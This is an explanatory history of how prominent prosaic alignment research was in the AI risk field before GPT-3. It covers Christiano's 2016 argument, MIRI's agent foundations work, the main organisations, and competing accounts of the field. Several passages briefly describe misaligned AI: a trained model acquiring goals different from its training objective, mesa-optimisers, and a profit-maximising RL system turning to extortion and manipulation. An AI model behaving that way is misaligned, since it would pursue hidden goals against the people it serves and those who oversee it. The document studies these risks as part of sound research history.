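# How central prosaic alignment was in the AI risk field before GPT-3

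## What prosaic alignment is, and who was in the field from 2014 to 2020

Prosaic alignment is research on how to align advanced AI built with roughly the machine learning techniques that already exist. The researcher Paul Christiano made the case for it in 2016, when the AI risk field was still small. The field here means the people and organisations working explicitly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. According to a common account of its history, most researchers did mathematics about idealised agents and prosaic alignment was a marginal interest until 2020, when large language models, especially GPT-3, proved the minority right.

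That account conflates three questions: how much safety work used machine learning, how much of it aimed to align AI built with present methods, and how much of it considered systems like language models. Someone who trained game-playing agents to behave safely in 2017 was using machine learning, but may not have expected such methods to lead to human-level AI, and may never have thought about text prediction.

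### Alignment

Christiano calls an AI system aligned when it is trying to do what people want it to do. He explained why this is difficult in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a long 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Developers can readily train a system to raise a number, such as profits, clicks or hours spent on a website, but they do not know how to train one to pursue the things people care about that the number stands in for. He reserved "safety" for the broader task of working out what might go badly with AI and what technical or political work would help.

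Definitions of alignment vary. In a later interview with Filan (2021), host of a podcast on alignment research, Christiano called his narrow property "intent alignment". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, instead defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

Much of the machine learning work of the period used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, called the reward. A programmer can write the reward for chess in one line, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody can do that for "help us govern well". Reward learning is an attempt to solve this problem by having the system infer what it should aim at from human behaviour, people's comparisons between outcomes, or their feedback.

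### Christiano's case

Christiano set out his argument in a November 2016 blog post, shortly before he finished a doctorate at Berkeley. He used "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do what people can do across the board) to mean a system that replicates human behaviour using more computing power and many refinements, but no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Two years later he described it to 80,000 Hours as AI that "doesn’t involve any unknown unknowns". He said it could be built by defining an objective, taking a very broad class of models such as a giant neural network, and adjusting the model's internal numbers by small repeated corrections (gradient descent) until it scores well.

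Christiano said that an alignment researcher can treat the whole recipe as a black box. It takes inputs and produces outputs, somebody specifies how good the outputs were, and the box adjusts to do better. Machine learning researchers might find a future system quite unlike their work in 2018, even though the alignment problem had not changed at all. So "prosaic" does not refer to any one architecture, and a language model can fit the definition even if no one working on prosaic alignment in 2016 expected language models to matter. In his 2016 post, Christiano guessed that prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because he thought other frameworks would need new ideas to exceed human performance.

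He gave the example of an autonomous company run by an RL system that maximises profit. While the system is weak, the law constrains it and the shareholders receive the profits. A much stronger system might beat human firms at making widgets and at lobbying, extortion and manipulation, and its owners would have no way to express "look after our interests" as a reward. They could agree with their competitors to hold such systems back, but each company could gain by cheating.

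Christiano thought prosaic alignment was worth working on even if prosaic AGI was unlikely. He claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, and argued as follows.

- Researchers can start now. The alignment proposals he knew of depended only weakly on the details that developers would learn while building prosaic AGI. Even if every possible design needed its own solution, the cost of guessing would have a limit. Someone who works on the likeliest design, with probability *p*, does useful work with probability *p*, so knowing the design in advance would speed things up by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If the likeliest design has a one in four chance, that is a factor of four.
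- The work probably carries over. Whatever AGI people do build is likely to use many of the same techniques, and whoever uses them will have to cope with the alignment problems they bring.
- Early arrival matters most. If powerful AI comes soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, and fewer people will have prepared for it. His rough guess was that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later.

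Someone could accept all of this and still think prosaic AGI unlikely, as Christiano more or less did. In 2018 he thought it somewhat less than 50% likely that the then-current wave of enthusiasm for deep learning would continue until human-level AI.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that two kinds of sceptic were reasonably common. One kind doubted that existing techniques would go far, in which case the research would be about the wrong kind of AI system. Christiano was not very worried about this. He thought that if researchers in the 1960s had worked on aligning expert systems (programs that combine hand-written rules and facts), they would have met many of the same philosophical problems and had good practice as a field.

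The harder objection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest non-profit devoted to AI alignment. Its researchers granted that prosaic AGI might arrive but thought that aligning it was probably hopeless. They argued that even with a perfect objective, one that scores behaviour exactly as human values would, training only selects a model that behaves well in the training situations, and that model might have entirely different goals. They pointed to evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving offspring but produced humans who want many other things and act on those wants once their surroundings change.

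Christiano replied that evolution never tried to prevent this, whereas human trainers can search for situations in which a model would misbehave and train on them, a method known as adversarial training. He thought the analogy showed a possible problem but did not show that it was unsolvable. In the 2016 post he had argued more generally that calling prosaic alignment infeasible means ruling out every approach anyone might think of, and that no existing argument came close to doing that. If it did turn out to be infeasible, that would be well worth learning early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination. Asked in 2018 how the dispute would look in 50 years, he gave a 50 to 60% chance that his own view would clearly have been right and perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that MIRI's would.

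In his 2016 post, Christiano wrote that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. This suggests that he did not think it already was, but the post does not measure how much attention the problem was getting.

### Agent foundations

Prosaic alignment is usually contrasted with agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning, decision-making and agency. MIRI is the organisation most closely associated with this work, which includes the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

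In the textbook picture, an agent is separate from its world, and the two exchange messages. A chess program, for example, receives a position and sends back a move, but it is not part of the board. A warehouse robot is part of the world it acts in. Its computer is a physical object that somebody can unplug, and to predict what will happen in the warehouse, the robot also has to predict its own computation.

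This causes a problem for decision-making. A program might choose between a left door and a right door by working out what would happen if it took each one. If it can read its own source code and deduces that it will take the left door, then "I take the right door" is false. In ordinary logic, an if-statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so "if I go right, I win a fortune" and "if I go right, I lose everything" are both true, and neither helps the program choose. A decision theory for such an agent needs some other account of "would".

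When Christiano described MIRI's research to 80,000 Hours, he named this difficulty and a related one, how to reason about systems that contain oneself or agents like oneself. Gradient descent produces a network with some way of thinking inside it that nobody has understood. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand good reasoning directly, so that they could explain why a system built on it would be aligned, and perhaps build that system more efficiently.

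The two programmes overlapped somewhat, so a researcher's employer is a poor guide to which kind of research they did. Christiano thought MIRI's questions were relevant to his own, such as whether a team of aligned agents working together stays aligned, though he guessed that MIRI's work was several times less effective at answering his questions than work aimed directly at them. MIRI also had a machine learning agenda. Taylor (2016) laid out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community.

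### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, worked on AI strategy and did some technical research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at UC Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a safety team that was a small part of the company. So did OpenAI, the laboratory that Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed at its founding in 2015. Christiano worked there after his doctorate. Ought was a small research non-profit that studied how to break hard questions into pieces that people or machines could answer separately. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, made AI risk a focus area in 2016 and became one of the field's main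 funders.

Some people had ties to several of these organizations. In 2021, Filan introduced Christiano as a former OpenAI researcher, a research associate at FHI, a board member at Ought and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Counting the field's members from lists of affiliations may therefore count the same person several times.

### From *Superintelligence* to GPT-3

*Timeline of AI safety*, a public wiki, is a convenient source for most of the main events.

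- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the idea of catastrophic risk from AI to a wide audience. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical research, opens.
- 2015: Researchers meet in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. OpenAI starts.
- June 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three co-authors release *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presents accident risk as a set of machine learning problems.
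- August 2016: CHAI launches.
- November 2016: Christiano makes his case for prosaic alignment.
- 2017: DeepMind releases *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds that test learning algorithms for unsafe behaviour. Existing algorithms do badly.
- July 2018: The AI Alignment Forum opens in beta as the successor to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.
- November 2018: MIRI announces that it will keep most of its research unpublished by default.
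- February 2019: OpenAI unveils GPT-2, a language model, and at first withholds the full version for fear of misuse.
- Mid-2020: OpenAI unveils GPT-3. Given a suitable prompt, the one model can add numbers, summarise text, answer questions and write essays.

Burden puts the field's turn towards experiment near the start of this period, describing work before 2014 as largely theoretical and saying that the success of deep learning then drew in more and more empirical research. That would place the change years before GPT-3, though an experiment with a neural network is not necessarily prosaic alignment.

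### Ways of being central

A line of research can be central in several ways. Many people may work on it, ideally counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs) because so many of them divide their time. It may get a large share of the money, or of the papers and citations. Organisations may put it at the top of their stated agendas. Researchers may believe its premises, which for prosaic alignment means expecting AGI to come from existing techniques. Or it may get a lot of attention in forum threads, talks and the essays that newcomers read first.

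These measures can give different results even when one person is describing the same moment. Christiano told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that he thought discussion of AI safety in general had grown faster than AI as a whole. By his account, the share of researchers working on safety had also risen, maybe doubled, and the number of papers at a big machine learning conference aimed explicitly at getting AI to do what people want had gone from none or one to a few.

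Other gaps have simpler causes. After November 2018, MIRI could hire staff and spend money while adding little to a count of publications. A grant for the general support of an AI laboratory counts as safety funding even if most of the laboratory's staff work on something else. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a one in five chance can still work full time on prosaic alignment, for the reasons Christiano gave, but a survey of beliefs would count them as a doubter. A few prolific writers can write most of a forum's posts while most of their colleagues publish elsewhere or not at all.

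## Three accounts of the field before GPT-3

People who remember the years before GPT-3 disagree about what AI safety researchers were doing. Some remember a field of mathematicians who studied imaginary agents until language models made the mathematics seem irrelevant (the mathematics account). Others remember machine learning researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, with MIRI as one small group among several (the machine learning account). Still others think it hardly matters which group was larger, because the machine learning researchers were also preparing for a different kind of AI from the one that arrived (the wrong-target account).

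### The mathematics account

In 2023, a defender of mathematical research said that a decade earlier, AI safety had been nearly synonymous with obscure mathematics about hypothetical agents. In this account, many people in the field stopped thinking about the mathematics as machine learning kept succeeding and large language models followed. Even Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, had concluded that advanced AI would arrive too soon for the work to have much effect.

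The defender thought people had given up too early, because advanced AI might still be a long way off and methods that keep roughly human-level systems in check might fail on far more capable ones. The defender also pointed out that many machine learning projects on safety study problems that theorists had identified years earlier. If so, the mathematics account could hold even if there were only a handful of theorists, since they could still have chosen the problems that everyone else went on to study.

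In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, explained why they started with mathematics. In their view, an AI much more intelligent than people will decide what happens unless people arrange matters very precisely, so people need a guarantee almost as strong as a proof. Researchers can't get that guarantee by experimenting on today's systems and extrapolating. They would need a theory of intelligence, which they could then apply to real systems. Shah admitted that this sounded "kind of dumb" even to him as he said it, because the theory did not exist yet.

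MIRI's researchers may also have meant to use the theory themselves. Wei Dai, a long-time participant in debates about AI risk, said so in the comments under *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. Dai said that MIRI planned around 2013 to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that he could not find a clear retraction until much later. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai replied that someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had later told him it was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. If Dai is right, the hypothetical agents seem more remote now than they did to MIRI's researchers, who hoped to build something like them.

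Critics of agent foundations often tell the same history. One thought the theory had lost contact with reality and that the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. This critic argued that by the mid-2010s neural networks plainly did not fit the theorists' assumptions, such as unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and its world. (MIRI's work on agents that are part of their own world was an attempt to drop that boundary.) In the critic's account, many researchers carried on anyway because theory was more fun than running experiments, and because arguments about ideal agents had brought many of them into the field.

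Another reader, who had worked around machine learning on and off since the 1990s, remembered MIRI's papers from the 2010s as treating alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution. The papers reminded this reader of Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from hand-written logical rules. The impression came from abstracts in the reader's feeds. When someone objected that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc's approach for years, the reader accepted the correction but still found the work a bit off.

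Both sides can use this history to support their position. Defenders of agent foundations want money and talent to return to it, and their case is stronger if the field once took the work seriously and then dropped it for poor reasons. Critics who moved to experiments can say that the field corrected a mistake. Not everyone with a personal connection to the work promotes it, though. An early contributor, also commenting under *What just happened?*, called agent foundations an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AIs that companies are now developing.

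### The machine learning account

In the 2019 podcast, Shah went through the field one organisation at a time. CHAI's published work was mostly about how to get AI systems to do what people want. DeepMind's safety researchers took several approaches. Jan Leike worked on reward modelling, in which a system learns from people what counts as a good outcome, while Victoria Krakovna worked on side effects, which Shah interpreted as a way to stop a system doing anything catastrophic even if it does not know everything people want. At OpenAI, some researchers were trying to make deep reinforcement learning more robust and get it to do what people intend. Others there were looking for a design that could plausibly lead to an aligned AGI, and Ought's work was close to theirs. Shah described FHI as having no single direction.

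The list also included MIRI, and the host suggested starting there because its work might seem the most unusual. Shah summed up MIRI's attitude as "We're confused, let's be less confused", and said its researchers could then think about how to get AI systems to do good things. In another talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah presented MIRI's research on agents that are part of their world as one topic before turning to the problem of specifying what a system should do.

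Shah warned that he did not know all the organisations well and was probably somewhat wrong about each. An overview like his also gives a group of three people as much space as a group of thirty, so it cannot show that most researchers used machine learning. But it shows that by 2019 someone inside the field could describe it without putting agent foundations at the centre.

Adam Gleave, of the safety research organisation FAR AI, gave a talk called *AGI Safety* some months after the release of GPT-4. He described the risks people discussed from the early 2000s as largely theoretical, because no system of the time came close to having the properties that worried them. He dated the shift to 2016, when many leading AI developers started safety or alignment teams and academic machine learning researchers began to take more interest.

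Ngo dates the change to about the same time. In *What just happened?* (2026), another post in his series, he describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic and experimental work, starting around the time of OpenAI's founding and Open Philanthropy's arrival in the field. He counts *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step. Amodei was one of the main people behind the new approach but published little about his views, so Ngo follows the change mainly through Christiano's writings.

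By about 2018 there were three similar proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check unaided.

- In Christiano's iterated amplification, many copies of a system that imitates a person work together on a task too hard for one of them.
- In Geoffrey Irving's debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges which one is right.
- In Leike's recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

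Ngo calls the shift only partial because he thinks Christiano never established a defensible research strategy. According to Ngo, people soon accepted almost any argument for building AI systems, or for allying with AI companies, as a safety strategy.

Other writers add names. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech listed eight researchers who seemed to believe that at least some work on current systems would carry over to AGI: Shah, Christiano, Krakovna, Catherine Olsson, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Amodei and David Krueger. He was guessing from their public statements and what they chose to work on. In a 2022 forum discussion, someone asked whether any cautious people had tried experimental alignment research before Redwood Research and Conjecture, which were both new at the time. Another participant replied that Irving, Leike, Christiano, Shah and probably others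 had been doing it a few years earlier.

A newcomer who mapped the field in 2022 described prosaic alignment as having developed alongside deep learning, largely inside OpenAI and DeepMind, with experiments on RL agents. In this account, models like GPT-3 only slightly shifted the focus of existing research, so language models play a smaller part than they do in the mathematics account.

Shah and Gleave belong to the tradition this account puts at the centre. Shah went from CHAI to DeepMind's AGI safety team, and Gleave's research includes finding weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, but he now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He also argues that alignment researchers at the big laboratories did a lot to speed up AI. They could only have done so if they were active and influential early on, so he too has a reason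 to date the change early.

### The wrong-target account

In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, a commenter in an online discussion wrote that a lot of AI safety work increasingly looked as if it would help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe, rather than the kind people were actually building. The commenter thought this was partly excusable because many researchers had been worried about the worst case, in which something innocuous starts to improve itself and gets out of hand. The commenter considered a language model a fairly gentle warning by comparison.

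The comment was about safety work in general. Besides the mathematicians, it applies to the researchers who trained game-playing agents, since that work may have taught them little about systems trained to predict text.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI believed an AI would need some kind of body, real or simulated. One team trained AI systems to control characters in virtual worlds, by analogy with human evolution. As far as he recalls, the only people there who worked on anything to do with language around 2018 and 2019 also used game-like worlds, where they trained characters to follow instructions. Ngo did some of this work with Leike and a colleague. In 2019, Leike argued in a presentation to the safety team that AGI might be about six years away, partly because he expected deep learning to keep improving as developers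 scaled it up. It seemed to Ngo that almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic to this view except Shane Legg, one of its founders. At OpenAI, by contrast, Ngo writes that researchers who had trained agents on human feedback in toy environments soon moved on to language models.

The 2020 commenter used "prosaic" for the systems that companies were building. Christiano's definition is wider, so the wrong-target account could mean two things. One is that researchers used small RL agents as stand-ins for a future AI whose workings they did not claim to know, which would make their research ML-based but not necessarily prosaic. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that most existing techniques for getting AI systems to do what people want were unlikely to scale to superintelligent AI, and that nobody claimed they would. He saw them as incremental progress.

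The other possibility is that researchers did expect AGI to come from existing techniques, specifically reinforcement learning, as Christiano guessed in 2016. In that case, their work would have been prosaic alignment in the full sense, but focused on the wrong kind of system.

Someone else in the 2020 discussion gave reasons why a researcher might sensibly keep working on other kinds of AI.

- They might think prosaic alignment so hopeless that they should prepare for the case in which AGI takes a long time.
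- They might have the wrong skills. If changing fields would cut their output to, say, 60% of its usual level for years, they should wait until they are fairly confident that AGI will be prosaic.
- They might simply think prosaic AGI less likely than other people do.
- They might be unable to find a well-defined project to join.

Another participant imagined a tiny organisation in 2010 that tried to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs. It might have produced early results, attracted money and talent, and been ready when deep learning took over. It might also have become a laughing stock by 2015, once researchers had abandoned those designs. AI techniques changed a great deal in those few years, and a researcher who bet on reinforcement learning in 2017 was choosing a method that had just helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top Go players.

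The 2020 commenter had started worrying about AI only that June, and so had no earlier research to defend but also few memories of the field. People who had predicted that deep learning would keep improving with scale have more to gain from this account, because they deserve more of the credit if both the mathematicians and most of the machine learning researchers failed to predict it.

### What each account predicts

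None of these accounts comes with a list of predictions. The table sets out what one would expect to find if each were true.

| | Mathematics account | Machine learning account | Wrong-target account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcounts | Most technical researchers do agent foundations, at MIRI or elsewhere. | Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and universities outnumber those in agent foundations. | Same as the machine learning account. |
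| Budgets | MIRI and similar groups get a large share of the money for technical work. | Most of the money for technical work goes to ML-based safety research. | Same, but grants describe games, robots and reward learning, and seldom text. |
| Papers | Most are about decision theory and logic, and machine learning papers take their problems from them. | Most report experiments on trained systems or propose ways to train them. | Experiments use games, small simulated worlds and robots. Few use language models before 2019. |
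| Agendas | Problems about idealised agents come first, and machine learning appears late or as a sideline. | Learning from people, robustness and supervision come first. | The AI in the agenda acts in an environment to earn a reward. |
| Surveys | Most researchers favour theory and doubt that existing techniques will lead to AGI. | Many researchers think that work on current systems will carry over to AGI. | Researchers expect AGI to come from agents trained by reinforcement, and few mention text prediction. |
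| Years that matter most | 2016 to 2019 | 2016 to 2019 | 2017 to mid-2020 |

Figures from 2013 or 2014 would not settle much, because Gleave describes the field before 2016 as theoretical and Ngo dates the start of the change to about the same time. The 2023 defender, writing about "a decade ago", may have meant only the years around 2013, in which case the defender and Gleave agree and could both be right. The mathematics account conflicts with the machine learning account only if it claims that agent foundations stayed dominant until language models arrived. That claim would be much weaker if agent foundations researchers were already a minority in 2017.

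Headcounts are the most direct way to choose between those two. Budgets are less reliable because a theorist needs little more than a salary, while an experimental group also has to pay for engineers and computing. Agent foundations could therefore have had half the researchers and much less than half the money. Neither measure would settle whether the theorists chose the problems that other people worked on. That would require checking whether machine learning papers on safety cite the theorists or address their questions.

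The wrong-target account agrees with the machine learning account about who did the research and who paid for it, so headcounts and budget totals cannot test it. Testing it requires looking at which systems researchers trained, which future systems they described, and how they thought AGI would come about.

The machine learning account could also be entirely correct without showing how much of the research was prosaic alignment. Leech attributed to his eight researchers only the belief that some work on current systems would carry over to AGI. Someone can believe that and still expect AGI to need ideas nobody has had yet. People could also work on prosaic alignment while doubting that prosaic AGI would come, so a survey would have to ask both whether they worked on it and whether they expected prosaic AGI.

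## What counted as alignment research, and what counted as prosaic

People disagree about what counted as alignment research and which of it was prosaic. They can therefore agree about what every researcher did and still arrive at very different estimates of prosaic alignment's share of the field. The size of the field depends on whether alignment research includes work on fairness, for example, or a study of blurred images by someone who had never heard of AI risk. The amount of prosaic work depends on whether an experiment with a neural network is enough to qualify.

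### How far alignment extends

In April 2018 Christiano published a post on his narrow definition of alignment, under which a system need only be trying to do what people want. He compared such a system to a human assistant who buys apples, thinking the boss likes them. The assistant is aligned even if the boss prefers oranges. Learning of this preference would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

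Christiano had earlier called this problem part of "AI control", following Bostrom, and had used "alignment" more broadly for the question of how to build AI that shares human values, including work on what those values are. He changed his terms in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" and suggested "alignment" instead. The new definition left out the problem of deciding which goals are right, the problem of honest mistakes, and precautions such as locking an AI in a secure computer.

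Wei Dai objected that the new definition moved some urgent problems out of alignment. An AI might need to help people work out their own values, or protect those values from manipulation by other AIs. The definition treated these tasks as matters of competence, which made them sound less important. Dai also thought that MIRI had used the word earlier, in a broader sense. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to play down a line of research, but he still wanted a word for the narrower problem. He added that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his definition.

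If he was right about that, the narrow definition excludes very little agent foundations work but more of the machine learning work. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses how to stop a robot from breaking things while it learns its way around. That depends mostly on what the robot knows, and Christiano counted knowledge as competence.

Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, included a much wider range of research in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They listed 29 technical research directions that might help prevent human extinction, and they expected people to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons.

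Critch and Krueger thought safety research had concentrated too much on one person, or one united institution, giving instructions to one AI system. They argued that once a powerful system works, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers will want to sell copies. Their example was the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came from the trading algorithms of competing investors, even though each algorithm could have been doing what its owner wanted.

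They also dropped the assumption that the danger has to come from AGI. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, and an AI system that copied itself fast enough might be unstoppable even if it could do few of the things people can do. Research on such a system might help prevent extinction, but it would not be prosaic alignment, because there would be no AGI to align. They did not assume that any particular kind of AI would be the dangerous one either, whereas the reward modelling agenda that Leike and colleagues published in 2018 was about reinforcement learning. Counting all 29 directions as part of the field therefore adds a great deal to the total and much less to the prosaic part.

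Whether a paper mentions extinction does not settle whether it belongs to the field. Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier research agendas, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and two from MIRI, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them.

In a follow-up post later in 2020, Critch rated ten research areas out of ten on how much they would help with existential safety, and called the ratings entirely subjective. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained systems, got 8, and agent foundations got 3. Preference learning, which covers much of what other people called reward learning, got 1, mainly because companies already had good reason to work on it. He also rated how neglected each area was. Between 2015 and 2020, the neglect rating for preference learning fell from 5 to 1, while the rating for agent foundations fell from 9 to 8.

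By Critch's ratings, preference learning, one of the main topics of ML-based safety research, had become crowded and was of little use for preventing extinction. It would therefore look central in a count of researchers, but would have almost no weight if that count were adjusted by his ratings.

### Research by people outside the field

Many of the directions that Critch and Krueger listed already had researchers with no particular interest in AI risk. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech tried to estimate how much such people contribute. He counted MIRI, the safety teams at AI companies, and university groups such as CHAI and FHI as the explicit field, then asked how much of the remaining academic AI research would help align AGI.

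His formula is:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims to make present-day systems safe.
- CS is the proportion of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the proportion of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

Work on robustness can fit either half of the formula. A company that wants its image recognition to work in fog pays for research that counts as capabilities work. The same research makes a driverless car safer, and some of it may still be useful for AGI.

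Leech multiplied the relevant share by the number of academics working on AI, which he estimated very roughly at 84,000 to 103,000. He then cut the result by 80%, because he assumed that adjacent research does only a fifth as much good as the same amount of research aimed at AGI. He still concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the explicit field's. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers.

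Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 90% of AI research is about capabilities and 2% is about short-term safety. Suppose also 5% of the capabilities research helps with short-term safety, and 10% of everything that helps with short-term safety also helps with AGI. The relevant share is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.65%. That is 585 people out of 90,000, and the 80% discount leaves 117, close to the number of researchers on one of Leech's lists of the explicit field.

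SL, the relevant share, matters most because it multiplies everything else. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, this share is close to zero however many academics there are. The discount for working on a relevant topic without knowing about AI risk is also a guess. One commenter on the post thought it might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. With the invented numbers, a 10% discount leaves about 527 people and a 98% discount leaves 12.

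To check the model, Leech looked for useful ideas from academia. Some were highly theoretical, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power, and the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Critch estimated that only about half of the world's progress in agent foundations came from MIRI, and he pointed to groups led by Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Joe Halpern at Cornell. A broader definition of alignment research therefore includes more theory too, although it adds much more academic machine learning.

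Buck Shlegeris replied to Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other aims will probably not help much with its core problems. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He guessed that the explicit field had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which he took to mean that the discount on academic work should be much bigger than 80%. He also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and he named two from the explicit field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech answered that the nine were just ones he had happened to come across.

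They were closer than they sounded. If the explicit field did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else did the other 30%, nearly half as much. With the invented numbers above and an explicit field of 100 people, Shlegeris's guess implies a discount of about 93%.

Leech had listed Shah among the researchers who expected some work on current systems to carry over to AGI, but Shah largely agreed with Shlegeris. He accepted that the different kinds of research overlap, but he would have been surprised if most of the areas Leech named mattered much for aligning AGI. He also said that one could make the same argument about almost any cause. For example, a huge number of academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on animal welfare, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected.

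This was an argument about how useful adjacent ML research is. Someone who makes image recognition work in fog because a car company needs it may end up helping to align AGI, but their choice of topic is not evidence of what people worried about AI risk thought was worth doing. Motive is therefore a better test than usefulness for judging how central prosaic alignment was in the AI risk field, but it is harder to apply because people do not always make their motives public. Leech had met several academics who were interested in aligning AGI but had never said so anywhere he could cite.

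### When machine learning research is prosaic

Leech also wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine learning agenda, apparently in case AGI turned out to be prosaic. Bensinger replied that none of MIRI's major research programmes had focused on prosaic alignment. He thought people were confusing three claims.

- Aligning prosaic AGI is feasible.
- AGI may come from techniques descended from current machine learning.
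- Working with machine learning ideas and systems can help people understand how to align AGI.

According to Bensinger, MIRI's machine learning agenda relied on some combination of the claims about descent and understanding, but not on the claim that aligning prosaic AGI is feasible. He thought the agenda's premise was that aligning an AGI would first require deep new insights into intelligence. Prosaic alignment is an attempt to align an AGI without them.

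A researcher could publish papers on neural networks without necessarily doing prosaic alignment. In 2017, one researcher might have expected AGI to be a huge neural network plus one great idea that nobody had yet had, perhaps about memory or planning. That AGI would build on existing techniques, but it would not be prosaic. Another might have had no opinion about where AGI would come from and used small neural networks to study how a learner misreads its goal, much as biologists use fruit flies to study heredity.

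Research may count as prosaic alignment even if the researcher doesn't believe that prosaic alignment is feasible. Christiano thought the problem was worth attempting partly because it would be useful to learn that it had no solution, so a researcher could work on it while expecting to fail. The research only needs to aim to align AGI built with present methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

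In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discussed lowering the "alignment tax", the extra cost of insisting that an AI system be aligned, by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms aligned. Making existing algorithms aligned is prosaic alignment by the definition in his 2016 post, but designing new ones may not be if the designs depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

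AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, a later introduction to the subject, repeats Christiano's phrase about AGI without fundamentally new ideas. It describes prosaic alignment as assuming that AGI will be like this, whereas Christiano needed only a better than 10% chance that it would be. The same page describes the research as often concrete and empirical, because people can try their proposals on existing AI systems. That description is fair, but a newcomer could easily conclude from it that experiments are what make alignment research prosaic. Someone can do prosaic alignment with pen and paper, by working out how to supervise a future system that gradient descent produces, while an experiment with a neural network may have no connection with prosaic AGI.

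### Eight projects

Bensinger's three claims suggest three definitions of prosaic work.

- Under a strict definition, the project tries to align AGI built with existing techniques, or to find out whether anyone can.
- Under a middle definition, the project is about AGI that descends from existing techniques, even if building or aligning it will take new ideas.
- Under a wide definition, the project uses machine learning systems or concepts to study safety. This is close to ML-based safety research as a whole.

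Applying all three to well-known projects from 2016 to 2020 shows how much the choice matters. Five of these projects are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, MIRI's machine learning agenda, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Christiano's iterated amplification and Leike's reward modelling agenda.

The sixth is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The seventh is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley published the same year. It is a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. The last is a 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A mesa-optimiser is a trained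 model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its trainers used.

| Project | Strict | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction (2016) | No | No | No |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | No | Arguable | Yes |
| MIRI's machine learning agenda (2016) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | No | Arguable | Yes |
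| *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Iterated amplification (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward modelling agenda (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mesa-optimisation (2019) | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
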